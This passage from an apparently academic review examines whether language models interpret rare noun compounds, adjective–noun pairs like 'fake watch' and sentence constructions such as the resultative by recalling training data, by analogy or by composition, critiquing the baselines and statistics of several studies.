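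Coil and Shwartz attribute GPT-3's success largely to copying definitions, or parts of them, from its training corpus. The table gives little support for this. As they note, most four- and five-word n-grams in correct paraphrases of rare compounds were absent from C4. Correct paraphrases of existing compounds overlapped with C4 by almost the same amount. If GPT-3 had copied definitions of existing compounds and had none to copy for rare ones, the existing compounds should show much more overlap.

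The reversal is better evidence that copying caused some of the errors, though part of it would arise without copying. A correct paraphrase of a rare compound must combine words that seldom occur together, such as "chocolate" and "crocodile", so its n-grams will tend to be rare however the model produced them. An answer that ignores one of the nouns can avoid that rare combination. The opposite pattern for existing compounds rests on little data, because fewer than one in twenty of those paraphrases were wrong.

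Coil and Shwartz also report that 97% of the copied n-grams for existing compounds came from correct paraphrases, against 80% for rare compounds. These figures are close to the percentages of all paraphrases that were correct, which were 95.6% for existing compounds and 83.8% for rare ones. We would expect them to be close if copying had nothing to do with correctness and if correct and wrong paraphrases were about equally long.

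### How much overlap to expect by chance

Short n-grams also match unrelated text, so a search of this kind needs a baseline. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) reports that 69% of the three-word sequences in human-written test text also occurred in the training set, a modest collection of Wikipedia articles. For text generated by small models trained on that set, the figure was 78–83%. C4 is much larger, so an overlap of 53–66% for GPT-3's three-word sequences is unremarkable, although definitions of odd objects may overlap less than encyclopedia prose.

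Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, made the comparison at a larger scale. For each position in a text, their search tool finds the longest run of tokens ending there that also occurs in the corpus. They used it to compare text generated by the Pythia models with the Pile, the models' training data. Their first human baseline, text set aside from the Pile, was contaminated. A quarter of its documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training data, so they switched to scientific papers and Reddit posts written after the Pile was collected.

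In this newer human text, 95% of two-token runs already occurred in the Pile, but only 2% of ten-token runs did. For the largest Pythia model, the figures were 92% and 7%. The model's text overlapped with the Pile slightly less than the human text did for runs of up to four tokens, and more for longer runs. Copying therefore becomes visible only in longer runs. Coil and Shwartz searched for runs of three to five words, which is close to the length at which model and human text overlap with the Pile equally, though the match is inexact because tokens are often shorter than words. Searching C4 for the human paraphrases they already had of the same 105 compounds would have given them a suitable baseline.

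C4 is also only a stand-in for GPT-3's training data, which OpenAI did not release. That data included books and Wikipedia as well as web pages, so a definition missing from C4 may have been in one of those sources. The search can miss reworded copies, as *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) points out. It also does not check whether the matching text had anything to do with the compound, so "shaped like a" would count as copied even if it came from a page about clouds.

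When a model's training data is public, it can be searched directly, without a stand-in. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) describes a test that searches the training corpora of OLMo and Pythia models for the n-grams in their stories, poems and solutions to practical problems. The test applies the same search to human-written answers, and it combines originality with a rating of quality so that original nonsense does not score well. The same design would suit rare compounds if the search also looked for passages where the compound and its explanation appear together.

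### Help from similar compounds

If GPT-3 did not copy its correct answers, it may have worked them out from other compounds. Coil and Shwartz suggest that it had probably seen similar ones and could generalise from them. Some psychologists think people interpret compounds in much the same way. Shen and Baayen (2026), in *Compound Interpretation Is Based on Analogy*, tested this idea with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent meanings. They predicted a compound's meaning by adding the vectors of its two parts, then adding the average change in meaning found in other compounds with the same first part and the average change found in those with the same second part.

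On 44,731 Mandarin compounds, this method was generally more accurate than one that applies a single learned rule to every compound. It kept its advantage when Shen and Baayen used common compounds to predict rarer ones. It also better predicted how quickly readers recognise a two-character compound as a word. It did worse on three-character compounds, which have fewer relatives to draw on.

Someone who interprets "chocolate crocodile" by analogy with "chocolate bunny" still relies on memory of the familiar phrase, even without having memorised a definition of the new one. Choosing a rare pair of nouns therefore does not rule out help from memory. A model that has learned only that "chocolate" before an animal means a sweet in that shape would interpret "chocolate crocodile" correctly, but would have no basis for interpreting a pair of nouns that doesn't resemble any phrase it knows.

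### Compounds made of nonsense words

Li, Carlson and Potts (2022), in *Systematicity in GPT-3's Interpretation of Novel English Noun Compounds*, also tried to remove the help that familiar words give. They built on an experiment in which Levin and colleagues asked people what new compounds such as "stew skillet" and "swamp squash" might mean. When the head noun named an artefact, people tended to take the modifier as describing how the thing is made or used, so a stew skillet is for cooking stew. When the head noun named a natural kind, they tended to take the modifier as describing an essential property, such as where a squash grows.

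Li and colleagues tested GPT-3 on 38 of these compounds, using three styles of prompt and four settings of temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. They classified the 456 answers without seeing which prompt or setting had produced them. In the best condition, the mix of relations in GPT-3's answers correlated with the human mix at 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-3's training set might have included Levin and colleagues' data, so Li and colleagues also wrote new compounds that shared no words with the old ones. GPT-3 behaved in much the same way on these.

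Li and colleagues then replaced the nouns with the strings "gmtomflxri" and "putrlv". The prompt might define the first as a tropical yellow fruit and the second as a piece of furniture, and GPT-3 had to explain what a "gmtomflxri putrlv" was. The correlation with the human pattern fell to 0.105. They also had to discard many more answers as unusable. In about 30% of the discarded answers, GPT-3 had swapped head and modifier, for example by treating a banana table as a kind of banana.

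They conclude that GPT-3 may have relied on what it had learned about particular words rather than on general concepts such as "artefact". The experiment supports this only in part. The nonsense strings stood for odd pairs like "banana table", which differ from Levin and colleagues' compounds, so the two correlations are not directly comparable. The human pattern also came from people reading real words, and people might do worse too if they had to remember two definitions and combine unpronounceable strings.

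Even if the conclusion is right, it concerns a different kind of memory from the one that makes idiom tests ambiguous. The fact that people cook stew in skillets is general knowledge, and it helps a model interpret a compound it has never seen. Neither GPT-3 study establishes that models interpret new compounds by recalling memorised expressions, although Miletić and Schulte im Walde cite both in support of the view that models process multiword expressions largely in that way. GPT-3 gave humanlike interpretations of compounds whose definitions it is unlikely to have stored, and it failed when it could not use knowledge of the individual words either.

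### Newer models

Later tests agree that models can interpret new compounds, but differ on how well. In *ChatGPT, what is a 'Glasanwalt'?*, Brunner and Pohle (2025) gave GPT-4o invented German compounds such as *Glasanwalt* ("glass lawyer"). They found that it interpreted them very well and consistently, favouring relations typical of the two nouns, especially the head. *Can AI mimic the human ability to define neologisms?* (2025) reports that AI definitions of new words differed from human ones more for compounds than for blends or words formed with prefixes and suffixes. But when a compound has several sensible readings, an AI definition can differ from a human one without being wrong.

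*Enhanced Noun-Noun Compound Interpretation through Textual Enrichment* (Ye, Tu and Pustejovsky, 2025) compares existing and new compounds using a benchmark by Rambelli and colleagues. It has 668 existing compounds and 124 new ones, which they made by replacing one noun with a more general term, much as "olive oil" might become "fruit oil". For each compound, the model chooses among nine descriptions of the relation between the nouns. The table shows accuracy with the benchmark's original descriptions.

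| Model | Examples in prompt | Existing | New, same head | New, same modifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 69.6% | 59.6% | 51.4% |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 65.0% | 61.3% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 59.1% | 34.5% | 30.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 59.1% | 58.0% | 47.9% |

Without examples in the prompt, both models did worse on new compounds than on existing ones, as they would if they had memorised the existing ones. But adding a single example raised Mistral's accuracy on new compounds with a familiar head by more than 23 points and left its accuracy on existing compounds unchanged. One example cannot supply definitions of dozens of other compounds, so most of the gap between the two must have come from difficulty with the task format. The remaining gap is larger when the head noun is the one changed. This fits Brunner and Pohle's finding that GPT-4o relies especially on relations typical of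 the head.

A low score in this format is also hard to interpret, because about 55% of the benchmark's compounds have more than one plausible reading, by Ye and colleagues' estimate. A trash bag, for instance, may be a bag that contains trash or one designed to hold it. People disagree about such choices too. Shen and Baayen cite a study of 600 English compounds in which people chose among 16 relations and agreed unanimously on only two compounds.

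In *Large Language Models Put to the Test on Chinese Noun Compounds*, Qiu, Chersoni and colleagues (2026) found that models can do badly at naming the relation between a compound's nouns, even when the compound is in ordinary use. They took 1,514 compounds from a Chinese newspaper and asked models to pick the relation that most of three trained annotators had chosen. The best model, Qwen-plus, was right 36% of the time. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was right 8% of the time, which is about the rate for random guessing. But GPT-4o-mini scored 80%, after seeing three examples, on a task that asked whether one sentence followed from another containing a compound, such as whether a steel lunch box is made of steel. The two tasks used different compounds, but the wide gap suggests that a model can know what a compound means without choosing the same label as the annotators.

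## Adjective–noun pairs: is a fake watch a watch?

To interpret "chocolate crocodile", a reader has to guess how the two nouns are related. An adjective is usually easier to interpret, since a yellow flower is a flower that is yellow. But with an adjective like "fake", it is unclear whether the thing still belongs to the category the noun names. Researchers can ask this directly ("Is a fake watch still a watch?") and score a short answer instead of judging a paraphrase.

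Linguists call an adjective subsective if the thing described is still an example of the noun, as a yellow flower is a flower, and privative if it is not. They have traditionally classed "fake" and "counterfeit" as privative, but the answer also depends on the noun. People usually accept that a fake or counterfeit watch is a watch, yet deny that a counterfeit dollar bill is a dollar bill. A watch has to tell the time, whoever made it, while a dollar bill has to come from the government. A solver therefore needs to know what the adjective changes and which properties the noun requires. The answer can also depend on the situation, since a fake crowd of paid actors is arguably a crowd and one of painted dummies is not.

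Adjectives combine freely with nouns, so it is easy to find meaningful pairs that hardly anyone has written. "Counterfeit scarf" and "fake reef" never occur in C4, the web corpus that Coil and Shwartz searched for compounds.

### Frequent pairs and absent pairs

*Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (Ross, Davidson and Kim, 2024) used adjective–noun pairs to test open models from 2023 and 2024. The newest of these models are now several generations old, but the test design is still useful.

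The study used human ratings that the same researchers had collected earlier. The pairs combined 102 nouns with six typically privative adjectives (*artificial*, *counterfeit*, *fake*, *false*, *former* and *knockoff*) and six typically subsective ones (*homemade*, *illegal*, *multicolored*, *tiny*, *unimportant* and *useful*). Excluding combinations that made no sense left 798 pairs. Twelve people rated each pair on a five-point scale from "Definitely not" to "Definitely yes". Of these pairs, 180 were absent from C4. People agreed about many of the absent pairs, and their ratings varied about as much for these as for frequent ones. The ratings were unpublished when the models were trained, so the models could not have memorised them.

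A smaller set covers 28 pairs, each with two contexts of about 50 words that point to opposite answers. In one context for "fake concert", a band invents a concert to claim a loss on its tax return. In the other, a political party disguises a fundraiser as a concert and hires a band that really plays.

Each prompt contained five worked examples with other phrases, such as "melted ice", followed by the question. Ross and colleagues calculated the surprisal of each of the five possible ratings and took the one with the lowest surprisal as the model's response, rather than having the model write an answer. This method requires access to a model's probabilities, which ruled out closed models such as GPT-4.

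With a context, a response counted as correct if it fell on the intended side of the scale, so "Unsure" was always wrong. People scored 79%, Qwen 2 72B scored 80% and Llama 3 70B scored 77%. Model scores here and below are for instruction-tuned versions unless stated otherwise. Six of the seven tuned models did about as well on absent pairs as on frequent ones. Ross and colleagues conclude that models assess whether each combination belongs to the noun's category when asked, rather than memorising the answer. GPT-3, by contrast, dropped 12 points on rare noun compounds, perhaps because they leave more for the reader to guess than adjective–noun pairs do.

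### Six pairs are too few

Only six of the 28 pairs with contexts were absent from C4. Each had two contexts, so the score on absent pairs is based on only 12 questions. Llama 3 70B answered nine correctly (75%). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 91%, so the model's true accuracy on absent pairs could be much lower than the 80% it scored on frequent pairs.

The one apparent failure to generalise is also weak evidence about what Llama 2 70B has memorised, because the result reversed when the prompt changed. With worked examples in the prompt, the model scored 70% on frequent pairs and 42% on absent ones, largely because it answered "Unsure" more often for the absent pairs. When Ross and colleagues removed the examples, it scored 55% on frequent pairs and 83% on absent ones.

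The contexts also make it possible to answer without interpreting the pair. Ross, Davidson and Kim (2025) acknowledge this problem in their follow-up, *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* If a story describes mannequins arranged around market stalls, a reader can decide whether they form a crowd even if the word "fake" never appears. The larger set has no contexts, so it is a better test of whether models can combine an adjective with a noun.

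### A rule that ignores the noun

Without context, there is often no single correct answer. Ross and colleagues first counted a model's rating as accurate if it fell within one standard deviation of the average human rating, rounded to whole points on the scale. The table shows some of the results, with three simple methods for comparison.

| Solver | Frequent pairs | Absent pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
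| People | 93.9% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 94.6% | 96.7% | 94.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 89.2% | 91.1% | 89.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 82.4% | 72.2% | 79.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 70.6% | 51.7% | 62.4% |
| Rule based on adjective type | 88.1% | 91.2% | 88.5% |
| Analogy using word vectors | 52.7% | 56.7% | 53.4% |
| Random guessing | 46.4% | 45.6% | 46.0% |

The rule gives "Definitely yes" for every typically subsective adjective and "Unsure" for every typically privative one. It doesn't use the noun, yet it scores almost as well as the best models. It succeeds on privative adjectives because people disagree so much about them that the middle of the scale usually falls within the accepted range.

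Ross and colleagues write that only Llama 3 70B beat this rule, but their detailed results show that Qwen 2 beat it by more. On absent pairs, Llama 3 70B did no better than the rule, while Qwen 2 beat the rule by about ten of the 180 pairs.

If most homemade things in a model's training data are ordinary examples of their kind, the model could learn to answer "yes" for any new pair that begins with "homemade". It would then do equally well on pairs that are frequent in the data and pairs that are absent from it, without memorising either or combining the meanings of the two words. Equal scores are therefore evidence against recall of particular pairs, but they are not enough to establish composition.

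Some of the models' errors seem to result from such a habit. People's ratings of "homemade cat" are spread evenly from "Definitely not" to "Probably yes", presumably because some imagine a cat made of cloth. All the tuned models except Qwen 2 put most of their probability on "Definitely yes".

The same table weakens the claim that even older models generalise. Five of the six Llama 2 models, tuned and untuned, scored 10 to 19 points lower on absent pairs than on frequent ones. The absent pairs were not harder for people. The mix of adjectives does not seem to explain the drop either. Random guessing does much better on privative adjectives than on subsective ones, but it scores nearly the same on frequent and absent pairs, which suggests that the two groups contain similar proportions of each adjective type. These older models may have relied on familiarity, or they may have answered less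 decisively when a phrase was unfamiliar.

Fixed answers can also distort newer tests. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, tested 12 models on three kinds of inference. One of the tests, PLANE, includes the valid inference that a red car is a red vehicle and the invalid inference that a small elephant is a small animal. Five models had a weighted F1 score of exactly 33.33, which is what a model would get by always giving the same answer if the test had equal numbers of valid and invalid inferences. However, a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity predicted the right answers better than chance. The models may therefore contain relevant information that their answers do not reflect, although Dhar and colleagues caution that their method cannot show whether a model uses it.

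### Matching the spread of human answers

To get a stricter measure, Ross and colleagues turned each model's probabilities for the five ratings into a distribution and compared it with the distribution of human ratings. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions *P* and *Q*, it is

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = H((*P* + *Q*)/2) − ½[H(*P*) + H(*Q*)]

where H is entropy, the average surprisal of an answer drawn from a distribution. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. An answer of "Definitely yes" with complete certainty would be far from the human distribution for "fake crowd", even though some people give that answer.

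Llama 3 70B came closest to people, with an average divergence of 0.17 both overall and on absent pairs. A regression controlling for adjective type and the human ratings estimated a difference of only 0.01 between absent pairs and the most frequent ones, which was not statistically significant. This is the study's best evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar pairs as well as familiar ones, because it rests on 180 absent pairs and the rule based on adjective type does badly on this measure, with an average divergence of 0.40.

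Llama 3 70B, the best model overall, still matched people only partly. Ross and colleagues treated a divergence below 0.25 as reasonably human-like, and the model met this standard on 75.3% of pairs. That figure overstates its performance on privative adjectives, for which the question is most interesting. Its divergence on those pairs averaged 0.26, which is worse than the 0.20 obtained by giving all five ratings equal probability. The model's good overall result comes largely from subsective adjectives, where its divergence averaged 0.08 and most people say yes.

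People disagree partly because they imagine different things. To imitate this, Ross and colleagues had Llama 3 70B write 12 short stories about each pair and then answer the question in the setting of each story. For "fake crowd", it classed hired fans outside a game shop as a crowd, but not mannequins at a Christmas market. The stories also brought its ratings of "homemade cat" closer to people's. But across the whole set, the method matched people on only 61.4% of pairs. Llama misinterpreted some phrases, such as "counterfeit attack", for which it described an attack involving counterfeit websites. For other pairs, it repeated one idea in all 12 stories.

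### Is an absent pair really new?

Selecting pairs with a count of zero is a simple way to find novel combinations, but the count has to come from the model's training data. The companies behind these models had not disclosed that data, so C4 was only a substitute, as it was for GPT-3.

Newer corpora and search tools allow better counts. *Dark & Stormy* (2025), a study of deliberately bad opening sentences, uses the search tool Infini-gram to count adjective–noun pairs in DCLM, a newer training corpus. "Ghastly armoire" and "mighty arrowhead" each occur fewer than ten times. DCLM is still a stand-in for the training data of the model under test, unless that model was trained on it.

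In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024), Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues avoided this problem by testing GPT-J, whose training corpus, the Pile, is public. They invented adjectives such as "pepulative" and confirmed that neither the adjectives nor the nouns formed from them occurred in the Pile.

Even in the right corpus, a count of zero shows only that the two words never appear side by side. A model could still have met the idea by reading about a "counterfeit silk scarf" or reading that a scarf on sale was a fake.

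Frequent pairs also pose a problem. A proverb often appears with an explanation, but someone writing about counterfeit watches has little reason to say whether they are watches. A model may therefore see a pair thousands of times and still have almost nothing to recall when asked this question. If so, equal scores on frequent pairs and pairs absent from the corpus would be unsurprising, and would not show that the model avoids recall on idioms or riddles, where the corpus does contain the answer.

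### Analogy as a rival explanation

A model that has never seen "counterfeit scarf" may still have learned about "counterfeit purse" and "fake watch". It could reason by analogy that a scarf is a similar accessory, that counterfeit purses and fake watches are still purses and watches, and that a counterfeit scarf is therefore a scarf. A model using composition would instead derive the answer from the meanings of "counterfeit" and "scarf". In her dissertation, *Artificial intelligence and fake reefs*, Ross (2025) names memorisation and analogy as the alternatives to composition that a study of language models has to consider.

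The 2024 study included a simple test of analogy. The method used word vectors to find adjectives and nouns similar to those in a new pair, combined them into known, frequent pairs, and averaged the human ratings of those pairs. As the table above shows, it did only slightly better than guessing. Ross and colleagues took the gap between this method and the larger models as a sign that those models do something more sophisticated.

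But the method was a weak implementation of analogy. On subsective adjectives it scored 43.1%, although always answering "Definitely yes" would have scored 99.3%. The follow-up's improved version reached 77% on absent pairs by the same measure, about 20 points more than the original. Much of the gap in the first study came from how the researchers implemented analogy.

The improved version stores the full human rating distributions for 279 frequent pairs. Given a new pair, it finds known pairs with similar nouns and, in some variants, one similar adjective, then averages the distributions of up to five of the closest. Ross and colleagues measured similarity with two sets of word vectors and with WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns by category, and found that the choice of measure made little difference.

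On absent pairs, the best versions of the analogy model diverged from the human ratings by about 0.25, compared with 0.17 for Llama 3 70B. The analogy model also failed on different pairs from Llama. Its divergence explained only 12% of the variation in Llama's, or 16% according to another passage of the study. Ross and colleagues conclude that analogy cannot fully explain Llama's answers, and that Llama is probably combining the meanings of the two words in some way.

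The comparison is uneven, however, because Llama 3 had learned from a vast amount of text while the analogy model had 279 examples. Those examples included one pair with "knockoff" and none with "unimportant". The version that used only similar nouns had a divergence of 0.55 on absent pairs, but this fell to 0.25 when Ross and colleagues gave it almost the same number of examples spread evenly over the 12 adjectives. Its poor performance had therefore come mostly from missing examples. The researchers acknowledge that they could not fully separate the limits of analogy from the limits of their data.

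Adding 340 pairs that people had suggested as analogies did not reduce the divergence, but most of these pairs had only one rating, which is a poor guide to a whole distribution. On the looser measure, which needs only an average rating, overall accuracy rose from 69% to 74%. A larger collection of pairs with more ratings each might narrow the gap with Llama further.

### What happens when people use analogy

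People have far more examples to draw on, so Ross and colleagues also asked them to reason by analogy. They selected 96 pairs on which the original raters had mostly agreed. For each pair, participants said whether they could think of a helpful similar phrase, typed it if they could, and then answered the question. After exclusions, 143 people remained.

They found an analogy in 56.4% of cases. More than half of their analogies kept the adjective, as in "knockoff watch" to "knockoff purse". Nobody found one for "fake impression".

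Analogy sometimes led people to an unusual answer. Most of the original raters had denied that homemade money is money, but people who thought of something like homemade cookies tended to accept that it is. Ratings also differed more from the original ones when fewer people could find an analogy. If the original raters had all used analogy, they should have made the same mistake about homemade money, so at least some of them probably did something else.

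The evidence for this is suggestive. Ross and colleagues chose nouns for "homemade" to make analogy difficult. They write in their introduction that the ratings of several pairs differed significantly from the originals, but their tests found no significant difference for any single pair. With at most 12 ratings per pair, the tests could have detected only a very large difference.

The experiment also shows how well analogy can work. On absent pairs, the ratings of people who used an analogy diverged from the original ratings by 0.14, less than Llama's 0.17. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the human experiment covered fewer pairs and excluded those with widely spread ratings. But they make it hard to argue that Llama's answers are too accurate to come from analogy. Some of the human analogies may have depended on composition, since a person who moves from "false impression"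 to "wrong interpretation" has probably already worked out what a false impression is.

### Evidence from made-up words

Hofmann and colleagues found direct support for analogy in a different task. Some English adjectives form nouns with *-ity* and others with *-ness*, as in "availability" and "selfishness". They compared GPT-J's choices for 200 invented adjectives with those of two programs, one that learns rules and one that relies on similarity to stored words. For adjectives in *-able* and *-ish*, which are regular, both programs matched GPT-J equally well. For adjectives in *-ous*, where both endings are common, the best similarity-based version matched 70% of GPT-J's choices and the best rule-based version 66%. For those in *-ive*, the figures were 69% and 66%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

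The margins are small, and choosing an ending is a different task from interpreting a phrase. But the regular cases show a problem that also affects adjective–noun pairs. Composition, analogy and a rule about the adjective all predict that a useful scarf is a scarf, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. Pairs such as "homemade money" are more informative because the predictions differ.

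In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, Wilson and Frank (2026) found that models may need a familiar word to generalise from. They taught people and small language models an invented verb, "blorked", in active sentences and tested whether they could use it in passive ones. People could do this even when the verb's use matched no English verb, as when white things blorked red things. The models succeeded only when the nouns suggested the meaning of an existing verb, as when people blorked drinks. The generative models had at most about 3 billion parameters, compared with 70 billion for Llama 3, so the result may not hold for larger models.

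Inferring a model's method from its answers is risky. Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, simulated learners that stored information about each verb separately and could not generalise from one verb to another. Yet by a published criterion, many of these learners appeared to have learned general classes of verbs before the details of individual verbs. The classes were in the data, so a learner that copied the data closely enough reproduced them.

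## Sentence patterns with open slots

Whole sentences follow patterns too, and some patterns carry a meaning that none of their words has. In "He hammered the metal flat", no word means "cause" or "become", yet readers understand that the hammering made the metal flat. Linguists call such a pairing of form and meaning a construction. This one, the resultative, has a noun, a verb, a second noun and an adjective, and it means that the action puts the thing named by the second noun into the state the adjective describes.

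Constructions differ in how much of their wording is fixed. *Dancing with Deer* places "let alone" at the fixed end and the resultative at the open end, with patterns like "the more you practise, the better you get" in between. A researcher can search a corpus for "let alone", but the resultative consists only of slots, so it has no single wording for a researcher to search for or a model to memorise.

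A model could still rely on memory if one way of filling the slots is much more common than the others. The dominance that a filling gains through frequent use is called entrenchment. For example, English speakers often express a result with "make", as in "I made my hair smooth". A model trained on thousands of such sentences might interpret them correctly but still misinterpret "I brushed my hair smooth", which uses the same construction with a less common verb.

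### Familiar patterns with unusual words

*Beyond Memorization* (Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models understand such sentences, using eight English constructions. Three contain fixed words: "let alone", "the more … the less …", and "way" in phrases like "eased his way into the room". The other five consist of slots, though some require a particular preposition.

The researchers took sentences from existing corpora and paired each with a second sentence. The model had to decide whether the first sentence makes the second true, makes it false, or leaves it undetermined. This task is called natural language inference.

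To make the answer depend on the construction, they generated the second sentences from templates. One template for the resultative is "The [verb]-ing did not cause [object] to become [adjective]". Applied to "He hammered the metal flat", it gives "The hammering did not cause the metal to become flat", which contradicts the first sentence. Other templates produce sentences that must be true if the first is. The finished set has 435 items.

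### The same form with another meaning

"I bought the apples fresh" has the same form as the resultative "He hammered the metal flat", but the apples were already fresh when I bought them. Linguists call the first construction the depictive. A reader has to use the meanings of the words to tell the two apart.

For their second set, Scivetti and colleagues found a lookalike for each of the five open constructions:

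| Meaning in the first set | Example from the first set | Lookalike from the second set |
|---|---|---|
| An action changes a thing's state | I brushed my hair smooth | A famous emperor buried scholars alive |
| Someone aims an action at a target | Marco grabbed at the ladder railing | Other units exploded at this complex |
| Someone moves a thing somewhere | We exported nickel to the United States | I introduced her to my boss |
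| Someone goes somewhere | The 23 scrambled to the rear of the sub | They're listening to the same podcast |
| Someone fills or supplies a thing | Samsung flooded the market with advertising | I use a mouse with my left hand |

The second sentences test both the correct meaning and the tempting one. For the buried scholars, one states that they were alive before the burial, which must be true, and another states that burying them made them alive, which cannot be. This set has 99 items.

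| Solver | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 58% |
| o1 | 90% | 46% |
| Llama 3 70B | 74% | 52% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 26% |
| People | 90% | 83% |

The first column suggests that the larger models can extend a construction's meaning to less usual words. The second suggests that they also apply the dominant meaning where it does not fit. For example, GPT-4o judged that "I bought the apples fresh" contradicts the statement that the apples were fresh beforehand, as it would if buying the apples had made them fresh. Altered riddles can cause a similar error.

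Three worked examples from the first set raised GPT-4o's score on that set to 96% but left its score on the second at 57%. The drop is also too large to be due to chance. Scivetti and colleagues assigned a 99% prior probability to the two sets being equally hard, and their statistical test still found overwhelming evidence of a drop for GPT-4o and o1, but weak evidence for people.

### Other explanations for the drop

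The explanation by entrenchment depends on frequencies that Scivetti and colleagues did not count. They had no access to the models' training data and no large corpus labelled for constructions, so they assumed that the second set's constructions were rarer. This is doubtful for some of them. "Listening to" and "use … with my left hand" are everyday English, and are probably more common than "scrambled to". Scivetti and colleagues concede that some of the broader patterns are frequent, and argue only that the specific versions they tested are less frequent.

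They did not count the supposedly unusual fillings of the first set either. "Flood the market" is a fixed expression, and so is "buried alive" in the second set. The sentences also came from collections of published and web text, so some of them may have been in the models' training data.

A model could also answer many items in the first set correctly without understanding the construction. For example, given "The jackhammer pounded us deaf", the model must reject the claim that the people were deaf before the pounding. Anyone who knows that jackhammers are loud could guess this from the words "jackhammer" and "deaf" in any order. A high score therefore does not by itself show that a model understands the construction.

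The test format allows other shortcuts. *CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) warns that models tend to accept a second sentence that shares many words with the first and to reject one that contains a negation. Both tendencies would help with the hammered metal, where the false statement contains "did not", but hurt with the buried scholars, where the false statement repeats the words of the original and contains no negation. A model with these tendencies could do well on the first set and badly on the second without misreading either construction. However, Scivetti and colleagues report that models did better on the first set when people wrote the second sentences freely, so the templates were not obviously revealing the answers.

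Some wrong answers may also reflect disagreement about the labels. After "He spoke to the workers on the street corner", the statement "He changed locations by speaking" is labelled impossible. But after "I introduced her to my boss", the statement that she stayed in the same place is labelled undecided. A cautious model might call both undecided and be marked wrong on the first, without having mistaken speaking for travelling.

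The human scores indicate how many labels are open to such disputes, because they measure how often one of the study's authors agreed with the label another had chosen. For the first set, the researchers revised the items until agreement reached 90%. On the second set, they disagreed about roughly 17 of the 99 items. GPT-4o got about 42 wrong. Ambiguous labels could explain some of these errors, but even if it failed on every disputed item, about 25 other errors would remain.

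Without worked examples, o1's score fell more than any other model's, from 90% to 46%, but its figures need more caution because the researchers ran it on only part of the first set to save money. GPT-4o's result doesn't have this problem. Its drop also doesn't come from the three constructions missing from the second set, since it scored at least 88% on each of the eight constructions with the best prompt.

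Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step lowered its score on the second set from 58% to 43%. If the model were just answering too quickly from a familiar pattern, step-by-step reasoning should have helped. The instruction may instead have made the model more likely to look for improbable situations in which a statement could be true, but accuracy scores alone cannot show whether this happened.

### Training on the test's format, and newer models

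Mackintosh, Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial (2025), in *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning*, tested whether fine-tuning would close the gap. They generated thousands of inference items for the same eight constructions and trained two small models on them. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 57% to 66% on the first set and from 33% to 39% on the second, where random guessing gives about 33%. Mistral 8B gained 14 points on the first set and one on the second.

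Mackintosh and colleagues conclude that the models rely on surface cues. But their training items covered the eight original constructions and not the lookalikes, so the models were given examples of when to apply the dominant meanings and none of when to withhold them. Scores on 99 items can also be unstable. GPT-4o scored 64% on the second set in their run, six points higher than in the original.

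Oba and Sugawara's own test removes the clues that ordinary words give to the answer. After "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma", the model compares the statement that helping Emma is harder than helping Lisa with the reverse statement. The names don't indicate which is true, so the model has to rely on "let alone". GPT-5 interpreted most of the nine constructions correctly, while open models with 70 billion parameters still failed on some. Replacing words with invented ones lowered models' scores substantially.

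This is better evidence than the jackhammer sentence is that a recent model can use a construction's meaning. But it does not retest the lookalikes, because most of the test contains only the dominant constructions. A version of GPT-5 also wrote the test sentences, which may have made them easier for GPT-5 to interpret.

### Removing a pattern from the training text

All these studies examine existing models, whose training data is mostly unknown. A researcher who trains a model from scratch can choose its training data. Misra and Mahowald (2024) did this in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* to study phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun.

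They searched a corpus of 100 million words and found 2,448 such phrases, in about 0.02% of its utterances. They then trained small models on the full corpus and others on a copy without the phrases. Each test item compared a good phrase that the corpus did not contain with four damaged versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". For a phrase *C* of |*C*| tokens, the score was

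SLOR(*C*) = (1/|*C*|) × log[*p*(*C* | preceding words) / *p*ᵤ(*C*)]

where *p* is the model's probability for the phrase in context and *p*ᵤ is the probability based only on how common each word is. Dividing by *p*ᵤ stops a phrase from winning merely because its words are frequent. An item counted as correct only if the good phrase beat all four damaged ones, which would happen by chance 6.25% of the time.

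Models trained on the full corpus got about 70% right, and models trained without the pattern still got 47%. The search for examples to remove could have missed some, so the researchers tested how much a few remaining examples would matter. They replaced 300 of the phrases with a scrambled version, and this barely helped models learn the scrambled pattern. Simple programs that only count runs of two or four words scored zero.

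The models learned the pattern partly from related ones, such as "a few days" and "six months is a long time", which also treat a plural amount as a single unit. When Misra and Mahowald removed these from the training text as well, the models' scores for the unseen phrases fell by more than when a random portion of text was removed. Among models trained on text that included the pattern, those given examples with more varied words generally handled new examples better.

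This experiment rules out recall of the phrase itself far more firmly than a low count in a substitute corpus can. Related phrases may still have helped the model, much as "chocolate bunny" may help with "chocolate crocodile". The test also covers only form, so a preference for "a beautiful five days" over a scrambled version does not show that the model can interpret the phrase.

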